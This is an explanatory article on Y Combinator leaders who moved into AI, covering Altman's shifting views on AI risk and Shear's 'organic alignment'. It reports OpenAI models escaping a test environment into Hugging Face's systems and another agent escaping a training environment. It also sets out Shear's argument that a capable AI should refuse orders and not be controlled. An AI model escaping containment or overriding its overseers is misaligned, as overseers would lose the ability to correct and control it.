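# Former Y Combinator leaders in AI labs and AI safety ventures

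## Who moved from Y Combinator into AI labs and safety ventures?

Y Combinator (YC) is a startup accelerator in California that gives very young companies a little money, advice and introductions in return for a small share of each. Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell founded it in 2005, and it has backed Airbnb, Stripe and Twitch. Five of its founders, presidents and partners later led AI labs or helped to start AI safety ventures. They are Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; Emmett Shear, briefly of OpenAI and then of Softmax; Daniel Gross of Safe Superintelligence and later Meta; Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund; and Blackwell, who joined OpenAI at its start. Altman and Shear have spoken publicly about AI often and at length, Ralston less so, and Gross and Blackwell very little.

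### How Y Combinator works

YC accepts companies in batches and invests in all of them on the same terms. According to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, it currently invests $500,000 in each company. The first $125,000 buys 7% of the company. The other $375,000 buys a further share, whose size depends on the best terms the company gives any other investor before its next priced funding round, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price.

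Both parts take the form of a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", in which an investor gives a startup money now and receives shares at the next priced round. Carolynn Levy devised the contract at YC in 2013, and YC's companies have since raised more than $15 billion with it, according to Y Combinator's *The SAFE*. In Nathoo's example, if a company's next investors agree to a valuation cap of $15 million, YC's $375,000 becomes 375,000 / 15,000,000, or 2.5% of the company. YC would then go into the priced round with 9.5%, which the new investors' shares would dilute. YC also keeps the right to invest more in later rounds.

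The sums used to be much smaller. YC began by paying about $20,000 for 6% of a company, according to *A New Standard Deal* (Ralston, 2020). Ralston, then YC's president, was setting new terms of $125,000 for 7%, which he expected would let YC fund as many as 3,000 more companies in the following years.

The president runs the firm, and partners advise the startups, though the partner title can involve very different amounts of work. In a June 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman explained that YC used "part-time partners" as a general name for people with some limited involvement, such as the investor Peter Thiel. So "former YC partner" can mean someone who worked there full-time or someone who occasionally advised founders.

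### The five careers

| Person | Role at Y Combinator | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Founder in the first batch, 2005; president, 2014–2019 | Co-chair of OpenAI from 2015; now its chief executive |
| Geoff Ralston | Partner from 2011; president, 2019–2022 | Founder of the Safe AI Fund |
| Emmett Shear | Founder in the first batch, 2005; part-time partner from 2011 | Interim chief executive of OpenAI, November 2023; then co-founder and chief executive of Softmax |
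| Daniel Gross | Young founder, later partner | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence; then Meta |
| Trevor Blackwell | Co-founder, 2005 | Founding member of OpenAI, 2015 |

On the podcast The Social Radars, Altman told its hosts, Livingston and Levy, a story that begins when he was a Stanford sophomore. He went through YC as a founder and returned nine years later as its president. He started OpenAI while he held that post and remained YC's president for the lab's first three years.

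Ralston took over from him in early 2019 and stayed until the end of 2022, according to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Before joining YC, he was on the team that built Yahoo! Mail, served as Yahoo's chief product officer until 2006, and ran Lala Media, a music company that Apple bought in 2009. He has also put his own money into more than 100 startups, and he now makes similar investments in AI safety companies through his fund.

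Shear spent most of the years in between running a company. He co-founded the live video site Justin.tv in 2006 and its offshoot Twitch in 2011, the year he became a part-time YC partner. He led OpenAI for two and a half days, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast on which he was a guest. Softmax's *Who we are* describes him as "extremely interim CEO" and adds that he was an independent alignment researcher before starting the company, which studies how AI agents might come to care about one another and about people. Gross, like Altman and Shear, was a YC founder before he joined its investing side.

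### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI (2015) used a slightly more demanding phrase in its launch announcement, "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". No agreed test separates "most" from "virtually every", so two people who disagree about how near AGI is may only be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

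OpenAI is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Softmax, which describes itself as a small team, is not one, and the Safe AI Fund does not train models.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend or value. These can differ, since a system that carries out one user's intentions may still damage things that most people value. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

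### How OpenAI grew out of Y Combinator

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to ask whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should develop it first. By late June he had a plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. Seven to ten researchers would begin in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology. Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. The researchers would receive a competitive salary and YC stock, so that whether they got rich would not depend on what they built.

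In October, Altman announced a nonprofit lab to house the project (*YC Research*, 2015). The lab was for work that takes a very long time, involves very open-ended questions or produces technology that no single company should own. He pledged $10 million of his own money and expected to announce the first research group in a month or two.

That group was to work on AI. In an early draft of the announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, the founders called it "the first group in YC Research" and said its long-term goal was to build beneficial AGI. Y Combinator appeared among the donors, who had together committed more than $100 million. Altman and Musk were also donors, and their only listed role in the group was as advisors.

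On November 20 Altman told Musk that the two of them would sit on the board of YC AI with Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher. Altman also wanted a bylaw preventing anyone from releasing technology that might compromise humanity's safety without the board's consent. In a reply that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him, Musk said that the lab should be independent of YC, though with its support, and that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary confused people's incentives. Two days later Greg Brockman, until recently the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk the draft. Musk asked for less emphasis on YC and suggested a figure of $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

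OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, under its new name, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The other founding members were Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba. The funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

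OpenAI's break with YC was far from complete. Of the nine donors on OpenAI's list, four belonged to YC's circle: Altman, Livingston, Thiel and YC Research. The others were Musk, Brockman, the investor Reid Hoffman, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. Staff were also still paid partly through YC. In the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman described offer letters from YC Research with a salary of $175,000, and a separate letter granting 0.25% of each YC batch for which the researcher was present, in return for advising YC. When Altman heard on launch day that the rival lab DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he proposed a raise for everyone, and the founding salaries went up by $100,000. In February 2016 the founding team still had YC stock in its package, and new recruits could take their bonuses in shares of YC or SpaceX, so Altman's original idea for pay largely survived. Musk had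 won the lab's independence from YC, but OpenAI launched as a nonprofit instead of the ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit that he had suggested.

OpenAI did not receive the billion dollars while it was purely a nonprofit. It later put Musk's gifts to the nonprofit at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). These figures come from one side of a lawsuit. If they are right, the draft's $100 million was much closer to what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit than the announced $1 billion.

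YC wrote in June 2020 that its former research arm, YC Research (by then called OpenResearch), was also no longer affiliated with it and had in practice operated independently for several years.

### Trevor Blackwell

Blackwell, a roboticist, was the only YC founder on OpenAI's research staff. He had studied engineering at Carleton University and earned a doctorate in computer science at Harvard, and his early papers were on computer networks and file systems. As a graduate student he worked on Viaweb, the online store software that Graham and Morris had started and that Yahoo bought in 1998. In 2001 he founded Anybots to build humanoid robots that people could operate remotely, and he ran it until 2012. Y Combinator's *People* credits him with building the first dynamically balancing biped robot, in 2007. Such a robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, as a person does,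 so it does not need large feet.

His known research at OpenAI continued in that area. An October 2016 paper on transferring skills from simulated robots to real ones lists him fifth of eight authors, all under OpenAI's name. Engineers like to train a robot's control policy, the rule for choosing each movement, in a simulator because practice there costs little and doesn't damage the robot. But simulators get friction, mass and contact slightly wrong, so a policy that works in simulation often fails on the physical machine.

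In *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (2016), Christiano, Shah and colleagues started from the hunch that a policy trained in simulation is usually right about where the robot should go next but wrong about the motor commands that will take it there. At each step, the policy proposes a command and the simulator predicts the resulting position. The system discards the command, and a neural network trained on the target robot's own movements picks the one most likely to reach that position. This network is the "inverse dynamics model" of the title, because it works back from a desired result to an action.

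The team first tested the method between pairs of simulators with different physics, using four simulated bodies that ranged from a two-link arm to a humanoid. The original policies worked under small physical changes but failed under large ones. The corrected policies worked under both, while older adaptation methods earned almost no reward in tasks with a lot of physical contact. The team then tested the method on a real Fetch robot. The paper is good evidence that Blackwell did research at OpenAI in 2016, but not of how much of the work was his. Its subject is robot control, which is a different problem from whether advanced AI might escape human control.

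The dates of Blackwell's time at OpenAI are only partly firm. OpenAI named him at its launch in December 2015, and Musk's congratulatory email that day went to him and the rest of the team. In February 2016 Brockman wrote of "gdb + Ilya + Trevor" as special cases in the pay scheme. He gave no surname, but Blackwell was the only Trevor among the founding members. Those records and the October paper cover 2016. The only source for his departure in 2017 is an online profile, *Trevor Blackwell*, which lists him as a researcher at OpenAI from 2016 to 2017 and a YC partner from 2005 to 2020. Such profiles often contain mistakes, so the 2017 date is plausible but unconfirmed. The same profile lists investments in Kind Humanoid and Standard Cyborg, and gives his interests as robotics and AI. YC now lists him as a retired founder.

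Blackwell has no known public statement on AI risk. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the launch announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Blackwell is named in the announcement but did not sign it, and many people join a lab for its research problems without sharing its leaders' views on danger. If he has discussed the subject, he most likely did so in one of two interviews. AI at Work's *Trevor Blackwell of Y Combinator* (2020) is a half-hour conversation about robotics and the use of AI in companies. In December 2023 he appeared on The Social Radars, where Livingston introduced him as her co-founder at YC and the founder of Anybots.

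## What has Sam Altman said about AI risk, and how has it changed?

Altman has warned since 2015 that AI could wipe out humanity, and he has helped build it for nearly all of that time. His proposed remedies have changed more than his description of the danger. He asked for regulation in 2015 and argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would be very hard and perhaps unwise. He sounded much more relaxed in 2025, but in November 2026 he called for limits on how capable AI becomes.

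### The warnings of 2015

Early in 2015, before he proposed an AI lab to Musk, Altman published two essays on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that most goals could make use of resources that people are using now, and that survival is a useful step toward many goals. A very capable program might therefore wipe people out without wishing them ill, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

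Altman gave no date for superhuman AI. He thought it was hard to hold a strong opinion on whether it was ten years away or a hundred, because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help, could make progress look slow and then suddenly very fast.

In his second essay, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked all governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, and thought the US would need a new agency to do it. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the rules might confine development to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and send parts of the code to outside reviewers. He doubted that any of this would work except against accidents, because people would always be the weak link. He thought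 a good outcome was possible but "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Ralston and "especially" Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

That June he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though great companies would come first. The line sounds like a joke, but according to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he also said that he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had just invested in a company doing such work.

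### Why he builds what he fears

Altman still gives the basic answer he gave Musk in 2015, that AI will arrive whether or not he works on it. He had already written that what happens with the first superhuman system would probably matter a lot. If both points are right, a careful lab can do some good by developing AI early.

He later made the first point in more detail with Brockman and Sutskever. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that the benefits of superintelligence were enormous, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying to build it. They argued that stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. By 2026 Altman had a further reason: alignment is a hard research problem, and researchers will need capable AI systems to help them solve it.

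The trouble with this argument is that every lab can use it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company, and each new competitor makes AI look more inevitable. The argument also assumes that a new lab does more to make AI safer than to speed up the race. Altman has never shown this, and it would be very hard to show.

### From the extinction statement to "The Gentle Singularity"

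In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that AI needed "urgent" regulation. Less than a week later he and two co-authors said superintelligence was achievable within ten years, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). He also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes the statement beside his 2015 essay, and the two are consistent.

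"The Gentle Singularity", an essay Altman published in June 2025, was much more hopeful about how people would live through the arrival of superintelligence. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote (quoted in AI News, 2025). He thought humanity was close to digital superintelligence, and that so far things were much less weird than one might expect. The "singularity" usually means a sudden break after which nobody can predict technological progress. In Altman's version, as Fortune (2026) summarized it, the change begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. He had also written in his 2015 essay that the change might be so gradual that people barely noticed it. By his own earlier reasoning, though, the developments he described were no less dangerous.

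### Iterative deployment and the 2026 principles

In April 2026 attackers targeted Altman's San Francisco home twice in one week. He wrote afterward that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer noted that Altman and other AI chiefs had themselves spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. That month OpenAI also published a 13-page paper on economic policy for the approach of superintelligence, in which it asked policymakers to rethink taxes, according to Mother Jones (2026).

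In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) then set out five commitments for OpenAI on April 26: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under resilience, he explained iterative deployment, which means releasing models step by step so that society and the developer learn from each release. OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but he credits it with leading to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out.

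Iterative deployment should lower risk because each release is only somewhat more capable than the last. People find out what the new model can do, and the developer corrects what goes wrong. Others have time to prepare, for instance by using it to fix security holes in widely used software before a stronger model arrives. This works as long as the mistakes are small enough to recover from. It does little about a model that causes harm inside the lab before its release. Altman wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company also had to make safe systems and work on alignment.

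The 2026 principles omit OpenAI's well-known promise, made in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping another careful, value-aligned project if it came close to building AGI first. They include only an expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman did not mention the charter, so he did not formally withdraw the promise. But a promise to stop competing is much stronger than an expectation of occasional collaboration, and by 2026 OpenAI had close rivals to which the promise might have applied.

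### The June plan

On June 8, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan called *Built for broad benefit*, in which they wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They thought full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when safety work fell behind. They wrote that commercial and national competition made it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

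The first of the plan's three goals was to build an automated AI researcher. According to the plan, AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028, and this kind of work would soon determine how fast AI improves. The plan called for the system to stay "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". An automated AI researcher is close to the self-improvement that worried Altman most in 2015. He suggested then that a person should have to approve every round of self-improvement, but the plan has no comparable rule.

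### The Hugging Face breach and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

The breach led several safety advocates to argue that OpenAI had passed its own threshold for halting development. The company's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, ranks dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards required at each level. At the top level, "Critical", OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports the views of three advocates. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed, based on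 a plain reading of the policy, but conceded that the wording was vague and that the breach might not have involved flaws severe enough to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer that question, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisors and a technical report.

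In a similar dispute in February, critics said OpenAI had skipped required safeguards on its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July breach reportedly had worked independently for days, which counts against OpenAI under its own February reasoning.

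OpenAI responded more fully on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra, an upcoming model, might warrant a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and OpenAI still gave no rating for the models that were involved.

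This placed a real burden on OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Helen Toner, who sat on the board that briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, called the pause a positive sign. It came days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI also wanted to keep its safety staff. Several senior members had recently left, and he thought more would have followed without a pause.

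But OpenAI continued some Astra training under the new security rules, and by mid-September it had made the model public. That may be consistent with the framework, which allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, which made it even harder for outsiders to judge whether the company had kept its commitments.

### Regulation and concentrated power

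On July 29, about a week after the disclosure, Altman said in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) described this as a change of approach by OpenAI but did not name a particular bill. It was less of a change for Altman, who had asked for regulation in 2015 and 2023 and had written in June about slowing development through an international body.

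Less than four weeks later, he warned about the opposite danger in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said that some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and he feared this would leave AI in the hands of a few companies or people. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) interpreted the remark as a rejection of Amodei's calls for more regulation. The words it quoted do not amount to a rejection, and Altman can consistently support safety laws while opposing ones that put a few firms or officials in charge.

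Altman ranks concentrated power alongside misuse and loss of control as a risk of AI. In his April principles, he said a future in which people hold power more widely would be much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In June, he and Pachocki added that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while broad access lets more people help build defenses. On this view, a remedy for loss of control could make things worse if it gives a small group control of AI.

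Broad access is also risky, because a model that helps people design a pathogen is more dangerous when more people have it. Altman has acknowledged this, writing that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI is also one of the few companies that could end up with too much power, and it keeps its strongest models closed. Altman's 2015 plan for the lab would have left the hardest decisions about its technology to himself, Musk and three other wealthy men, but he now wants democratic processes to settle the key questions.

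### September 2026

In early September Altman told Axios that from then on OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He did not want to sound "too doomer", and he thought things had gone better so far than people had expected. He called OpenAI's people "pragmatic centrists" who believed that "people should run the future, not AI".

Altman went further on September 15, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible safety case. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. He called the Hugging Face breach the company's biggest single wake-up call. A week earlier, Pachocki had said he hoped the whole industry would slow down, even as OpenAI described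 how AI was speeding up its own research, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

OpenAI's policy positions moved in the same direction. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety. Like Anthropic, it also agreed to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. That promise is easier to check than general support for regulation. OpenAI also wanted the US to lead work on global technical standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

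On September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, called for global standards and promised that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, his statement about risk would rule out nearly all frontier training, since no lab can prove that the risk is zero. The promise to slow down was better supported. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

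### Who should be in charge?

In a New York Times interview on November 18, Altman said that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", though people in Silicon Valley increasingly discussed or even advocated it. Brockman agreed, but the two differed over the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The outlet also reported that, after at least 80 incidents, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted a court to make OpenAI keep its agents inside their test environments. If that count is right, the July breach was one of many.

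Altman has changed his mind about whether an AI should run OpenAI. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded in October 2025, he said "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence could do his job better than he could (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). By July he was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO" because they want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* compared this with his earlier position and suggested that the new view was convenient for someone selling AI.

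Altman's stated reason in July was what people want, and he did not present it as a matter of safety. His 2025 wish does not flatly contradict what he said in November, because an AI that ran one company under a human board would not be ruling society. But he had OpenAI in mind, and an AI in charge of a frontier lab would help decide how to train and test its successors, which is one of the decisions he now most wants people to keep.

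Altman made his strongest statement on November 30, when he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than develop it in a form that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", as Constantin reported. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

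In the 2015 essays, the danger came from a machine whose goals took no account of people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman have since argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to make unlimited progress safe.

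As Constantin noted, the proposal does not include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure directly. In 2023, Altman objected that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance. Enforcing a limit on it might require much the same, and he has not explained what has changed.

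Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the announcement to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the labs setting the pace. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, made the same complaint about the whole industry. OpenAI replies that careful labs will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is a fair point about a long halt, which one company probably could not sustain alone, but it is a weaker reason not to take smaller steps. On the day of the proposal, Amodei announced two that required no agreement with OpenAI: Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

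## Why does Emmett Shear want AI that cares rather than AI that is controlled?

Shear thinks controlling AI becomes a mistake once it is capable enough, whereas Altman wants people to keep control as it improves. Shear argues that a powerful AI that obeys everyone will carry out terrible orders, and that if it has experiences of its own, forcing it to obey is slavery. He founded Softmax to learn how to train AI agents that care about people and would refuse to harm them. So far, his case against control is stronger than his evidence that this kind of training can work.

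### A self-described doomer

Shear discussed his fears about AI on The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 69* (2023), five months before he ran OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* later reported that he had put the chance of disaster at 5% to 50% and compared such a disaster to a "universe-destroying bomb" that would also kill any other species in its path.

In Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (December 2023), Shear gave a 1% to 50% chance that self-improving AI would already be on a fixed path to misalignment when it arrived. This question was narrower than the one he had answered earlier, so the lower figure doesn't mean he had become less worried. Shear distrusts single probabilities. He said a belief should have a range, just as a commodity has a buying price and a selling price. He was 90% confident that general AI was between four and 40 years away.

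Shear explained the danger to Segan in *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*. People were smart enough to build AI, so an AI as smart as a person should be able to improve it. Nobody knows whether each improvement makes the next one harder or easier, and the process may have no obvious end. Intelligence also doesn't guarantee good goals, so a system could become far more capable than people while pursuing something they don't want. In 2023, Shear thought large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, were still a long way from this. He thought they mostly matched patterns and had learned from fixed examples instead of by acting and seeing what happened.

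His views on slowing down were less steady. "I'm a doomer," he posted in August 2023, though he wanted faster progress in every technology except human-level AI. In September he wrote that if AI's current speed was 10 and a pause was zero, he would aim for one or two, according to Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’*. But in December he told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now". He now wanted the pause to come when AI was close to human level, so that researchers could study systems much like the dangerous ones and perhaps get help from them. He argued that engineers learn by building a small thing that works and then a bigger one. This is a reasonable argument for a late pause, but it weakens the case for the slowdown he had wanted three months earlier. A late pause also requires developers to notice in time that they are close, which is difficult if human-level AI could be four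 years away or 40.

### Fifty-five hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman on Friday, November 17, 2023. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023). The board belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, and could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent. Mira Murati, a senior executive, took over until Sunday, when the board replaced her with Shear.

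By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, a board member who said he regretted his part in the board's actions. Shear promised to investigate the dismissal and reportedly threatened to quit if the board would not explain it to him. After 55 hours and 32 minutes as chief executive, he handed the company back to Altman, whose return he had helped to negotiate. According to Gizmodo, Shear called this the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". A new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo took over deciding how to govern OpenAI.

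When he took the job, Shear wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". In December he added that he had seen no evidence that Altman and the board differed about AI's dangers or how soon it would arrive. His account deserves some weight because he dealt with the board directly, but he arrived after the decision and had less than three days to look into it.

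Reporting from that week suggests otherwise. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, thought an article by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported the theory that the dismissal came from deep disagreements at OpenAI over safety and how fast to commercialize. Both accounts could be true, since a long quarrel over speed can destroy trust without any single safety decision being the cause. The board's choice of Shear, a self-described doomer, fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, especially since he said he would not have taken the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models.

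Two years later Shear said he had told OpenAI that he would stay for at most 90 days. He saw his job as finding the best person to run the company, who turned out to be Altman. He would have left anyway, because OpenAI wanted to build a great tool and he wanted to work on something else.

### What cells have to do with AI

Shear argues that an AI has to be aligned to someone or something, and that it cannot serve two people who want opposite things. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems recorded in July 2025, he told host Patrick McKenzie that what AI companies call alignment is usually a system of control, in which the AI obeys its user or a set of written rules.

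Shear calls his alternative "organic alignment," an idea that comes from biology. Adam Goldstein, who co-founded Softmax with Shear and David Bloomin, had worked on how cells signal to one another and on simple forms of cognition in the biologist Michael Levin's lab at Tufts University. Softmax credits Goldstein with bringing the idea into its research.

A liver cell and a muscle cell do different jobs, but they depend on each other and share a deeper goal, the health of the body. Softmax's *scaling alignment* describes a body's cells as together forming a new individual, whose goals are more than the sum of the cells' goals. The cells have to keep adjusting because the body's needs keep changing. Shear thinks families stay together in much the same way, by constantly repairing their relationships.

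McKenzie brought up cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense. Shear replied that the immune system, like the police, only catches exceptions. In his view, most cells don't become cancerous, and most people don't become criminals, because they care about the whole they belong to. He added that cells exposed to something likely to make them cancerous often kill themselves first.

Shear uses "care" to mean the weight a system gives to some states of the world over others, which does not require feelings. A father, for example, pays more attention to how his son is doing than to a rock. Shear guesses that this weighting comes from whatever has helped a creature survive or earned reward for an AI in training.

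He also thinks care can be more or less self-aware. A cell is aligned with the body but doesn't know it. A dog knows it belongs to a pack. A person can ask whether this is the right group, and then join it, leave it or try to change it. Shear wants AI to reach at least the human level of self-awareness, because it will have to deal with groups that conflict and change. But an AI at that level could also choose not to belong with people.

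### The ability to align, and what an AI does with it

Shear distinguishes an AI's ability to align from the goals it ends up with. He explained the difference in a November 2025 conversation with Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. Erik Torenberg of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted the conversation, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures* has a transcript.

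An instruction to an AI only describes a goal. The AI must work out what the person meant, weigh that against its other goals, and choose actions that will achieve it. Shear's example is a game in which one player writes instructions for making a peanut butter sandwich and another follows them literally, jamming the knife into the lid because the first player didn't write "open the jar". People usually avoid such mistakes because they have a good theory of mind, meaning they understand what others want and believe. Shear calls the ability to infer, weigh and achieve goals technical alignment, and thinks AI's weakness at it is the main problem today. Krier was less worried, because language models had turned out to follow instructions more easily than many researchers expected.

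Skill and care are not enough to make an AI good. Shear acknowledged that care can be hostile, because people pay close attention to their enemies and want bad things to happen to them. So an AI must also like people. A strong theory of mind is as useful to a con artist as to a friend, so if Softmax builds agents with one, they will be better at both helping and harming people.

### Why an AI should be able to refuse

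Shear opposes controlling AI whether it is a machine or a being. If a superhuman AI is only a machine, he argues, it is obviously dangerous when it doesn't do what people tell it. An obedient one is also dangerous because it gives everyone who uses it more power than they have the wisdom to handle, which he compares to giving everyone an atomic bomb. A mad king needs other people to listen to him, and at some point they stop, but an obedient AI removes that limit. Shear made a similar point about surveillance. The East German secret police needed a huge share of the population to watch everyone else, but secret police with a human-level AI tool would not.

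Shear argues that if an AI is a being, controlling it without letting it influence us in return makes it a slave. Parents control their children, but children also control their parents, as a baby does by crying at night. Shear doesn't think today's chatbots are beings in the relevant sense, but he thinks a true AGI would be.

Shear concludes that the only good outcome is a being that cares about people. If someone asks it to do something terrible, "it'll tell you no", as a decent person would. He compares it to the US Army, whose soldiers he trusts because most would put the country before the chain of command if they had to choose.

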